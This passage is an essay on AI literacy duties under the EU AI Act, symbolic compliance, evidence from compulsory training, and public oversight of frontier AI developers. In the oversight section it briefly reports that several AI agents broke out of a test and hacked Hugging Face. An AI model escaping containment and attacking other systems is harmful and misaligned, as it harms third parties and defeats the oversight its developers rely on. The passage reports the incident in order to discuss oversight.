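This is good evidence that a prompt at the moment of decision can add something to training, although the gain could be anywhere from small to substantial. The trial does not separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. It also does not show that physicians became better at spotting errors themselves, since they may have trusted the other models' ratings instead of ChatGPT's recommendation. Relying on those ratings still protects patients when the models make different mistakes, but not if they have all learned the same one. A wrongly green light could also make an error more convincing.

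### An independent view, time and authority

A workplace can protect independent judgment by asking staff to record their own answer before they see the system's. Everyone in Kahn and colleagues' experiment did this, which may partly explain why even the public usually resisted wrong advice. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether the order made a difference. The practice also saves clerks no time, because they must assess every file themselves before seeing the system's score. An office could instead hide the score in a random tenth of cases and compare the clerks' decisions with the system's.

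Time to check an AI system's output helps only if staff have something to check it against. The physicians had plenty of time and other resources, yet many still made mistakes. A benefits clerk needs the earnings record behind a fraud score and enough time to read it. Managers who count closed files and reward speed will undo much of what a course on careful checking taught.

Authority to refuse is the least studied of these conditions. In the experiments described here, participants could reject the AI's advice without asking permission or explaining themselves to a manager. Workplaces are often less forgiving, because a clerk who accepts a wrong score has followed the procedure, while one who rejects a correct score has personally let a fraud through. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which makes accepting the score safer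 for the clerk. They also note that if official procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not the staff member. AI literacy training cannot correct such a procedure, but a manager can do so by making it as easy to reject a score as to accept it and by not punishing reasonable mistakes in either direction.

Giving staff the authority to overrule a system is also dangerous if they lack good judgment. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. An organisation therefore needs to know whether its staff overrule the system in the right cases. Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors in a system and pointing them out when staff miss them, and White and colleagues suggest a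 similar way to measure passport officers' accuracy at work. A benefits office could add a few invented files each month, some with correct scores and some with wrong ones, to find out whether its training works.

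## Does the duty on employers produce more than paperwork?

Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires employers to take measures to support AI literacy. An employer can usually show that it has done so with a course and an attendance list, but these don't show whether the course changed anyone's work. The article doesn't require employers to plant invented files and count how many errors their staff catch. Meeting a legal duty with visible structures and records that change little in practice is called symbolic compliance.

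### How employers came to define civil rights law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this idea from US employment law. According to *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the Talking About Organizations podcast about her work, the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance involved. Many set up equal opportunity offices, wrote policies and created grievance procedures. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to study how these structures spread. She argued that the law encouraged them because it was ambiguous, regulated procedures more than results, and was weakly enforced. An employer could easily show outsiders a new office, but they could rarely tell whether a manager had passed over a candidate because of her race.

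These employers need not have been cynical. Personnel managers and lawyers had to recommend something, and they often recommended what other firms were doing, until common practice began to look like the legal requirement. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman and colleagues (2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the existence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated, and they were most likely to do so when the person suing had little clout. Edelman (2016) calls this "legal deference to symbolic compliance" in *Working Law*, and it meant that employers helped define the law Congress had intended to control them.

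### Why Article 4 is open to the same problem

Article 4 is at least as vague as the law Edelman studied. Since July 2026 employers have had to support the development of AI literacy, but nobody has to reach a minimum level. Even under the stricter earlier wording, the Commission declined to set requirements for particular sectors, including finance and healthcare. When its questions and answers addressed whether it would publish a rubric for testing compliance, the Commission promised more examples, updated answers and a new webpage, but not a rubric.

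The duty's results are hard to see because employers do not have to test their staff, so many will have no evidence of learning to show an inspector. The Commission normally accepted a degree or experience in AI development as enough, although the organisation was still expected to check whether such people knew the risks of the systems it used.

Employers also write the evidence themselves, and an internal record of courses and other guidance is acceptable. They do not need an AI officer or a governance board, so an organisation may have nobody whose job is to check whether the courses work.

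The people who would gain most from good training cannot check it. Maria, the housing applicant with the wrong fraud score, has never met the clerk who refused her, and Article 4 gives her no right to know what the clerk learned. An American employee can at least see whether her firm's equal opportunity office does anything, and she can sue under the Civil Rights Act. If American judges deferred most readily to employers when plaintiffs had little power, someone in Maria's position should expect the same.

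There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. interface, a European think tank on technology policy, advised against certifying AI literacy before there is a validated way to measure it, because certification could become a "box-ticking exercise" and encourage untested courses. A compulsory certificate would have given employers something even easier to buy and display. But employers could be free to choose any course and still have to test whether it worked, without issuing a certificate.

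### What the Commission offers as examples

The Commission's main aid to employers is a collection of example practices. The first version, the European Commission's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025), came from a survey of companies in the AI Pact, who had volunteered to prepare early for the Act. The Commission sorted the practices by how far each company had carried them out. By November 2025 the collection had grown to more than 40 courses, workshops, awareness events and peer-learning schemes, according to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *Updated Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025).

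The AI Office checks that contributions are transparent and reliable before it accepts them, but not whether the training improved anyone's work. The European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025) carries a disclaimer that publication is neither an endorsement nor an evaluation, and copying an example does not create a presumption of compliance. That caution is sensible, but it may not prevent the process Edelman described. When the law sets no standard, an employer that copies a big company's published programme has a good answer to an inspector. The first version of the repository also had gaps where mistakes would be serious. Gültekin-Várkonyi found no practice in it for legal AI systems, such as those that predict the outcome of court cases.

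The Commission's account of its own staff training also covers only what it provides: a web portal, learning packages for general staff, managers and developers, resources for each AI tool, question sessions and a community of practice. The programme is probably better than most employers have, but the account leaves out what staff can now do.

Employers can find help elsewhere too. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), an announcement from a German learning platform, welcomed the weaker wording as pragmatic and recommended the platform's free courses on AI and on the Act. A free general course is probably enough for a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails, but it would give a benefits clerk very little help with a wrongly matched earnings record.

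A market in compliance tools has also grown up around the Act as a whole. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, tested 12 online tools that tell organisations which of the Act's rules apply to them. They ran six invented cases, including software that screens job applications and an email spam filter, through the eight tools that use questionnaires. The 48 reports this produced often repeated the legal obligation without specifying who should do what next. They warn that relying on the tools may create a "false sense of compliance". The study did not cover training, but an employer can file this kind of report as proof of effort.

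### How many employers train their staff

The best official figures come from Austria, where the national statistics office surveyed firms with at least ten employees between February and July 2025, just after the duty began. According to Statistik Austria's *IKT-Einsatz in Unternehmen 2025* (2026), 83 per cent of firms that used AI made AI-related training available to their employees. Of these, 94 per cent used self-study or colleagues passing on what they knew, 56 per cent ran internal courses and 37 per cent brought in outside companies. So about 46 per cent of firms using AI (0.83 × 0.56) ran an internal course, though staff did not necessarily take the training available.

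The German figures are lower. Friedrich and Kagerl's *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* (2026) reports that about half of the establishments using generative AI offered training in it or planned to. Only about a quarter already did, according to *Weiterbildung und Regelungen zum Umgang mit der Technologie in Betrieben* (2026), a chart from the same 2025 survey by IAB, Germany's public institute for employment research. More than half neither offered it nor planned to. Differences between the surveys probably explain part of the gap between the two countries. The German survey includes very small workplaces and asks about courses and training, while the Austrian one counts learning from a colleague. The law does not define training either, so an employer can choose whichever meaning suits it.

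In a 2025 survey of 1,005 people in Germany by Bitkom, the digital industry's trade association, 70 per cent of employees said their employer offered them no AI training. Some of them work for employers that do not use AI and therefore have no duty to them under Article 4, so the figure is hard to interpret as a rate of non-compliance. *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025), a guide from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports, based on a call for input, that work on AI literacy was developing more slowly than AI itself.

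None of these figures covers the length of the training or what staff could do afterwards. A little evidence about content comes from Austria, where 34 per cent of AI-using firms had internal rules on AI. About nine in ten firms with such rules covered data protection or other legal requirements, and about as many covered IT security. Data protection helps customers as well as the firm, but a clerk can follow all these rules and still accept a wrong score from an AI system.

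Employers' lack of time may limit training as much as unwillingness does. In a survey by the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), the regulator that now enforces Article 4 in Germany, firms named a lack of time, a shortage of skilled workers and legal uncertainty as obstacles to using AI. The regulator concluded that firms already using AI needed more help to build their staff's skills.

National authorities have had the power to enforce Article 4 only since August 2026, and no fine or order for poor AI training has come to light since then. Four months is too short for this to mean much, and the new wording leaves little to punish. There are also reasons to expect few cases later. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote in its priorities for 2026 to 2028 that its compulsory work left it without the capacity for work such as investigations on its own initiative. It added that it could not wait for complaints,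 because when violations of rights are invisible, complaints arrive too late or not at all. It was describing its work in general, but the point applies well to poor training, which the victim never sees.

### What happened when researchers tested other compulsory training

Nobody has measured what Article 4 training does to everyday work, but researchers have tested compulsory training on other subjects. The closest parallel is cybersecurity, where employers also want staff to distrust something that looks convincing. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Each month for eight months in 2023, the hospital sent every employee a fake phishing email and recorded who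 clicked.

The hospital also requires all employees to complete an online security course once a year, with videos and quizzes. In any month some had just finished it and others had taken it almost a year earlier. Earlier studies had found that what people learn from such courses fades within months, so recent trainees should have clicked less. They clicked just as often, and so did people whose training was overdue. This comparison could not detect a benefit that never fades, because the hospital did not excuse a random group from the course. On average 84 per cent of staff were up to date, and an auditor who saw only that figure could not have known that recent training made no difference to how often people clicked.

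The hospital also ran a randomised trial in which people who clicked saw either one of four training pages or, in the control group, only an error message. Overall, the trained groups clicked on later emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. For five of the ten emails, the table gives the share of people who clicked, using a simple average for the four trained groups.

| Subject of the fake email | Control group | Trained groups |
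|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment in staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training made almost no difference to how often staff clicked on the most tempting email, which was about holiday policy. The trained groups clicked slightly more often than the control group (1.9 per cent against 1.6) on one of the least tempting, about an Outlook password. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of all staff clicked at least once.

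More than half of the training sessions lasted ten seconds or less, and staff completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who received one but did not finish. Careful people may be more likely to finish, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished a page of plain text did no better than those who closed it. In earlier laboratory studies, volunteers spent up to a quarter of an hour on similar material and improved considerably. The experiments on AI literacy are more like those laboratory studies than like training in a working hospital, so employers will probably see smaller gains than the experiments found.

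The record of harassment training in American firms is also discouraging, with one exception. In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, Dobbin and Kalev (2019) followed 805 companies over 32 years. They could not observe harassment directly, so they tracked the number of women in management, reasoning that women often leave after someone harasses them. The number fell after firms trained all employees on which behaviour was forbidden, but rose after firms trained managers to look for signs of trouble and step in. Dobbin and Kalev also reported in *Why Diversity Programs Fail* (2016) that five years after companies made diversity training compulsory for managers, the share of Black women in management had fallen by 9 per cent on average, and white women, Black men and Hispanic people had made no gains. Voluntary training was associated with gains for several groups.

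These comparisons are between firms that chose different programmes, so some of the difference may come from the firms. Staff may also resent harassment and diversity training because they feel accused, whereas AI training is more likely to bore them. But the exception is directly relevant to oversight of AI, because the harassment training that seemed to work gave managers something to do when they noticed a problem, while the training that seemed to fail gave employees a list of rules.

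### How a formal duty can gain substance

Even a vague duty gives someone in an organisation an argument for spending money. A personnel manager who has wanted a proper course for benefits clerks can now tell the finance director that the law requires the office to do something. The German survey suggests that many employers would do nothing without the duty. Whether the money buys anything useful seems to depend on who is responsible for it.

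Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, used data on 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training on its own was among the least effective ways of bringing more women and Black men into management. Firms made the broadest progress when they made a diversity manager or committee responsible for the goal, and training worked better in those firms too. So the structures that Edelman treated with suspicion can change results when someone is accountable for them.

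For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers and others in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They found the strongest practices in the United States and Germany, where the rules were more ambiguous, while French and Spanish firms, under more detailed rules, concentrated on completing the required procedures. Completing a checklist was not enough for an American privacy officer, because the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, could object to any practice it considered unfair or deceptive, and state laws forced firms to tell customers when they had lost their data. Uncertainty about the regulator's next move gave these officers influence within their companies. The officers interviewed were leading figures in their field and had reason to describe their work as influential, so ordinary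 firms may have done less.

This complicates Edelman's account, in which vague law leads to empty procedures. The difference probably lies in what happens after a failure. American privacy officers worked under a vague rule, but the regulator was active and failures caused public embarrassment. Article 4 is also vague, but the regulator will rarely check and failures will stay out of public view. It also does not create a role like the privacy officer's. The Act's rules on high-risk systems come closer, because from December 2027 they will require many employers to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act.

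Training records have some value even when the training is poor. Suppose Maria's lawyer obtains the office's log and finds that every clerk watched the same video on writing prompts. The amended Article 4 still requires employers to consider the people on whom they use a system, and the log shows that the office did not. A union could use the same log to bargain for better training. But the American cases show that a record can also protect the employer. The log would help the office if a court checked only that training took place and not what the video covered.

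### Telling the two outcomes apart

The number of certificates or trained employees does not show whether training is real, because a paperwork exercise produces them too. Comparing the training that different staff receive within an organisation is more revealing. An employer trying to prevent harm should give a clerk who uses an AI score to reject housing claims longer and more specific training than a colleague who writes newsletters with a chatbot, while an employer that is mainly collecting records will give both the same course. An inspector could check this in an afternoon by comparing the training log with a list of the AI systems in use, then asking two or three clerks what they would do if a score contradicted a claimant's payslips.

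Measuring the effect of training requires a comparison group. An office with 400 clerks to train over a year could draw lots for the order in which they take the course, then compare how accurately trained clerks and those still waiting judge planted files. This costs little more than training them in alphabetical order. Without such a comparison, Ho and colleagues could have mistaken a month of unconvincing emails for evidence that the training worked, since the click rate ranged from under 2 to over 30 per cent depending on the email.

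The 2026 amendment provides another way to test whether employers trained staff mainly out of fear of the law. If they did, their courses should have become shorter or rarer once legislators removed the required level. The Austrian figures date from the year before the change and would be a useful baseline if the statistics office repeated its questions. Total training may still rise, because the share of Austrian firms using AI grew from 20 to 30 per cent between 2024 and 2025 and new users need some introduction. A better measure would be the share of AI-using firms that go beyond self-study and advice from colleagues.

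## Could an AI-literate public oversee advanced AI?

Most of the scrutiny described so far concerns systems that people have encountered, such as the fraud score that led to Maria losing her housing support. Democratic oversight also involves frontier models, the most capable AI models, and the companies that build them. Citizens might want a say in how fast these companies proceed, which tests a model must pass before release and who sees the results. AI lessons help less with these questions, mainly because only a few firms and governments have the relevant information.

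### Why a hiring tool is easier to scrutinise

A rejected job applicant has some of the evidence herself. She knows her qualifications and how quickly she was refused, and she can compare notes with other applicants. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying he had been turned down for more than 100 jobs after applying through its software. In May 2025 a US federal judge let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other older applicants. Workday denies that its software discriminates. Mobley did not need to see the code to sue, and a court can later order a company to hand over documents.

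Outsiders can also check many employers at once. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for these documents, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers decide whether their software falls under the law, so a missing report does not prove a breach. Even so, students with a little training produced evidence that the city did not have.

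When nobody outside a company has used its frontier model, the important facts about the model are inside the company. They include how fast its abilities are growing, how it behaved in tests and how well the company protects it from theft. A citizen can learn what such tests are for, but unlike a rejected applicant with a payslip, she has no evidence of her own to compare with the results.

### What outsiders can see of frontier AI

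Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently gave outsiders more access than companies usually do. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

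METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), while other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

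Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. From the public version, a reader with a good AI education could notice how wide the range of estimates is, who paid for the work and who could delete parts of it, but she could not check whether "twice as fast" is right.

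A risk report that Anthropic issued in August shows more clearly the difference that access makes. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concluded that they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. No reader could have worked this out from the public version, however well they understood AI.

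Elected representatives have fared little better. In November a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in a letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). Byrne recognised the case against publication but argued that it did not prevent Anthropic from showing the committee the report in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

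Byrne has the stronger argument. Publishing a method that makes AI research faster could intensify the race that worries the committee, so there is a real case for keeping it from the public. But that doesn't justify withholding the report from every elected representative. MPs might leak or misunderstand it, but they could reduce both risks by appointing a few expert advisers bound by secrecy.

The EU's highest court took a similar approach in a much smaller dispute in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that data protection law entitled her to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data, and that a formula would not be enough. If the company believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show those secrets to the regulator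 or a court, which would decide what she could see.

Governments see more than parliaments do, but the public has to trust what they report. In the written answer *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), a British minister stated on 3 December that the country's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. Yet *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British safety institute. Both statements can be true if the institute tests most of the leading models, or if Anthropic later changed its mind, but an ordinary citizen cannot tell which is the case.

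In the United States, even the rules for testing frontier AI models are largely secret. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In September the government released 132 pages, which still left the framework largely unknown, according to the AI commentator Gary Marcus in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides then reached an agreement, but the administration still withheld the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

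The government's index lists 30 withheld records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page AI pre-release review framework itself (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). Protect Democracy had also asked for the framework's legal basis and the names of its "trusted partners". Some details of how officials test a model for dangerous abilities might help an attacker, but it is much harder to see how the legal basis would.

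The European Commission has stronger formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models and restrict their sale, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a company that refuses access up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when the powers began. By October the Commission faced what Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes as its first enforcement test, concerning OpenAI and Anthropic.

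### How much must a citizen know?

Political scientists have argued for decades about how democracy can work when most voters know little about policy. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the American economist Anthony Downs argued that ignorance can be rational, because learning takes time and a single vote almost never decides an election. Suppose a voter could spend twenty hours studying AI policy. Her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, the better policy is worth €50,000 to her, and there is one chance in ten that studying will move her vote to the better side. The expected gain is

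0.0000001 × €50,000 × 0.1 = €0.0005,

or a twentieth of a cent for twenty hours' work. Schools can make pupils learn about AI regardless, but on Downs's reasoning those pupils will have little incentive to keep up as adults, and knowledge of AI dates quickly.

The expected gain is larger for a voter who cares about other people, as Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argued about voting in 2007. If the better policy is also worth €1,000 to each of 50 million fellow citizens, her expected gain from studying rises to about €500. Policy on advanced AI affects nearly everyone, so this reply to Downs is stronger here than on most issues. But the gain still depends on the one chance in ten that studying will improve her vote. If companies and governments withhold the evidence that would tell her which policy is better, that chance might be one in a hundred and the gain only €50, so secrecy also weakens her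 motive to learn.

Michael Schudson, a historian of the news media, thinks the ideal of the fully informed voter is unrealistic. In *The Good Citizen* (1998) he proposed a "monitorial" citizen, who scans the news without studying every issue and acts when something looks wrong. He compared this citizen to a parent at a swimming pool, who may seem to be doing nothing but is ready to jump in. This is a much more achievable aim for AI lessons. Citizens would need to know roughly what trouble looks like and which sources to believe when they report it. But unlike the parent, who can see the water, the public can't see research speeding up inside a company until an organisation like METR describes it.

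In a 1984 article, McCubbins and Schwartz responded to critics who complained that the US Congress neglected to supervise government agencies. They distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators look for violations themselves, from "fire alarms", in which legislators set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, then respond to the complaints. Fire alarms take less of legislators' time and effort and direct their attention to violations that people care about. By the same reasoning, nobody would need to watch every AI system, provided that the people harmed could raise the alarm.

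New York's hiring law is a test of that condition. The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and received two in the first two years, according to an audit the state comptroller published in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Few rejected applicants could have known that a company had not published a required audit, or that they could complain.

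Alarms work better when an incident is conspicuous. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September the chair of the Commons science committee asked the British AI minister in a letter what companies must report about such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). But an alarm goes off after something has happened, so oversight of irreversible harms needs patrols. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were closer to a patrol.

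In 1988 Californians voted on five rival measures to reform car insurance, all of them long and confusing. In a 1994 study Arthur Lupia found that poorly informed voters who knew which measure the insurance industry supported voted much like well-informed ones. The industry's position was a cue, a simple piece of information that stands in for detailed understanding. In *Uninformed* (2016) he criticised educators for choosing the facts they find important without showing that knowing them would improve any decision. By that standard, an AI course should spend less time on how neural networks learn and more on how to tell whose advice to trust.

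Cues are harder to interpret in AI policy than in the insurance vote, where voters could assume that the industry opposed measures that would cost it money. AI companies call for regulation themselves. White's correspondence with the Commons science committee mentions that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed principles for AI safety laws, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. A voter cannot easily tell whether a company backs a rule out of concern for safety or because it would burden competitors more. Other cues remain useful. The same correspondence asked how the chair of ARIA, a British public research funder, could keep that post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic, and people can see why that matters without understanding AI.

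Achen and Bartels are more pessimistic in *Democracy for Realists* (2016). They argue that most people vote by social identity and party loyalty, then adopt matching policy views. Better-informed partisans may only be better at defending their side. The media literacy trial in Bihar is a small example, as supporters of the ruling party got worse at spotting false stories that favoured it. Achen and Bartels also argue that voters punish governments for events beyond their control, such as droughts and the 1916 shark attacks off New Jersey. If they are right, teaching voters about AI would not make elections a good way to oversee it, since voters could remove a government over job losses it did not cause or re-elect one that supervised AI laxly.

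Fowler and Hall re-examined the shark attacks in 2018 and found little evidence that the attacks had changed votes. The broader finding about party loyalty is better supported, but it applies best to issues where the parties have taken clear sides. Where parties have not yet taken sides on AI, evidence may still influence opinion. That is a reason to teach pupils about AI early, before their views on it follow their party's.

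### Who can complain, and who does?

In theories of oversight that rely on citizens to raise alarms, the channels for raising them matter as much as the citizens. The EU AI Act offers several channels, but they give ordinary people the least access to the companies they know least about.

| Route under the Act | Who can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the AI Office or a national authority (Article 85) | Anyone; the AI Office requires a name | AI systems, such as a developer's own chatbot, but not the duties of companies that train general-purpose models |
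| Complaint about a model's developer (Article 89) | Companies that build products on the model, by name | Those duties, including safety tests for the most advanced models |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | A person whom the decision significantly harms | Decisions based on certain high-risk systems, whose rules start in December 2027 |
| Whistleblower report (Article 87) | People professionally connected to a company, anonymously if they wish | Breaches of the Act within the AI Office's remit |

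A citizen who believes that a company has skipped a safety test on a frontier model cannot use the public complaint form, because the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model developers. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opens a separate route for those breaches, but only to companies that build AI systems on the model. Such a company would be naming itself in a complaint against its own supplier, which may gain access to the file, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The citizen could still write to the Commission or to her MEP, but the Act gives her no formal standing.

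Insiders are better placed than the public to scrutinise AI because they can see what happens before a model's release. In November 2025 the European Commission opened its AI Act whistleblower tool to employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Reports of breaches of the Act have fallen under the EU's whistleblower directive only since 2 August 2026, according to the legal journal eucrim. Before then, people who made such reports had no automatic protection against retaliation under the directive. A few hundred engineers who know about this tool would probably do more for scrutiny of frontier AI than a few million pupils who know what a neural network is.

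It is too early to tell who will use the routes, and the Commission's page on the complaints tool gives no count of complaints. National authorities must report to the Commission every year, so the first useful figures may come in 2027. Some countries were not ready to receive complaints. When the Act's labelling rules took effect in August, Denmark had not yet named a supervisory authority, because an election had stopped the bill to name one. In B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), Johan Busse, chair of the country's Data Ethics Council, objected that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

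Public consultations attract more people, but mostly those with something specific at stake. The British government's consultation on copyright and AI drew more than 11,500 responses. Among those who used the online form, 88 per cent wanted developers to obtain licences in every case, and 3 per cent supported the government's preferred plan to let developers train on published work unless the owner opted out. Ministers have since backed away from that plan. Writers, musicians and their organisations did not need an AI curriculum to take part, because they had a clear interest and a simple demand, and the bodies that represent them explained how to respond.

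Technical standards get far less attention, although they will largely determine what the Act requires of high-risk systems in practice. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that large multinational companies do most of the work on these standards because they can pay experts to attend meetings for years. Non-profits, small firms and academics struggle to keep up. A school course could teach pupils that standards committees exist, but it would not give consumer groups the money to take part in them.

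The Dutch childcare benefits scandal suggests how these channels and intermediaries work together. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, using a risk-scoring system that took nationality into account. Parents had complained for years with little success. A lawyer who represented some of them, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL, and two persistent members of parliament made the affair public, and the government resigned in January 2021. Few of the parents could have known how the scoring worked, but they knew they had not committed fraud, and a lawyer saw that many cases looked alike.

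### Informing a few people well

Governments could teach a small group about AI in depth instead of teaching everyone the basics. A citizens' assembly or jury recruits people by lottery so that they resemble the population, gives them time with experts who disagree, and asks them for recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar but records each person's opinions before and after the discussion.

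| Event | People | Time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British citizens' juries on explaining AI decisions, 2019 | 36, in two juries | Five days each | Preferred accuracy in health care; valued explanations at least as much in hiring and criminal justice |
| Meta's Community Forum on generative AI, run with Stanford University, 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | A weekend | Majorities accepted human-like chatbots if users know they are talking to AI |
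| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 | Three weekends | Recommendations on how the EU should handle AI |

The British juries produced a more discriminating answer than an opinion poll is likely to. Most people asked in the abstract would probably say they want AI decisions to be explained, whereas the jurors had to weigh accuracy against ease of explanation. They chose accuracy for diagnosing strokes, where a mistake could kill, and gave more weight to explanations in recruitment, where a rejected applicant could learn from the reasons. The findings had a modest effect on policy, contributing to the British data protection regulator's guidance on explaining AI decisions.

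The other two events had less influence. Participants in the Meta forum became somewhat more favourable to AI, but Meta commissioned it, helped to set its subject and was free to ignore the result. The Belgian panel was still meeting when the European Parliament adopted the AI Act in March 2024, so its recommendations came too late for the most important law on the subject. Anthropic ran a related experiment in 2023, without deliberation, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The company later added one principle, on disability rights, to those for its commercial models.

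Unlike a mass public, a jury could see confidential evidence, though these events did not use that advantage. Courts already ask ordinary people to hear such evidence, and a parliament could choose thirty citizens by lot, bind them to secrecy and show them an unredacted risk assessment with expert help. They could then report whether the public version was a fair summary without revealing what was missing. Companies would object to the risk of leaks, and the jurors would depend heavily on their advisers, but the process would put people with no stake in the company closer to the evidence than any curriculum can.

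Informing sixty people does not inform the rest of the country, though, and a government can shelve their recommendations if nobody else is paying attention.

### Does knowing more change what people want?

If AI lessons are meant to strengthen public control, it matters that people who understand AI do not seem to want more regulation than the general public does. The Pew Research Center put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for a report published in April 2025. It found that 58 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of the experts worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. The two groups gave similar answers on regulation even though they disagreed sharply about the future, with 56 per cent of the experts but only 17 per cent of the public expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country over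 the next twenty years.

This comparison cannot show what teaching AI literacy would do, because people who choose to work on AI differ from the public in more than knowledge. But it is evidence against the idea that people want regulation only because they do not understand the technology. It also suggests that public ignorance is not what holds regulation back. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by Gillespie and colleagues (2025), 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation, while only about two in five had had any AI training.

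Researchers have tested how information about AI changes people's attitudes. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment with about 2,400 Americans, some of whom were told that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The forecasts made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but did not noticeably change their support for retraining programmes or a basic income. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether news about AI destroying humanity distracts people from present harms such as bias and false information. In experiments with 10,800 people, the news increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms.

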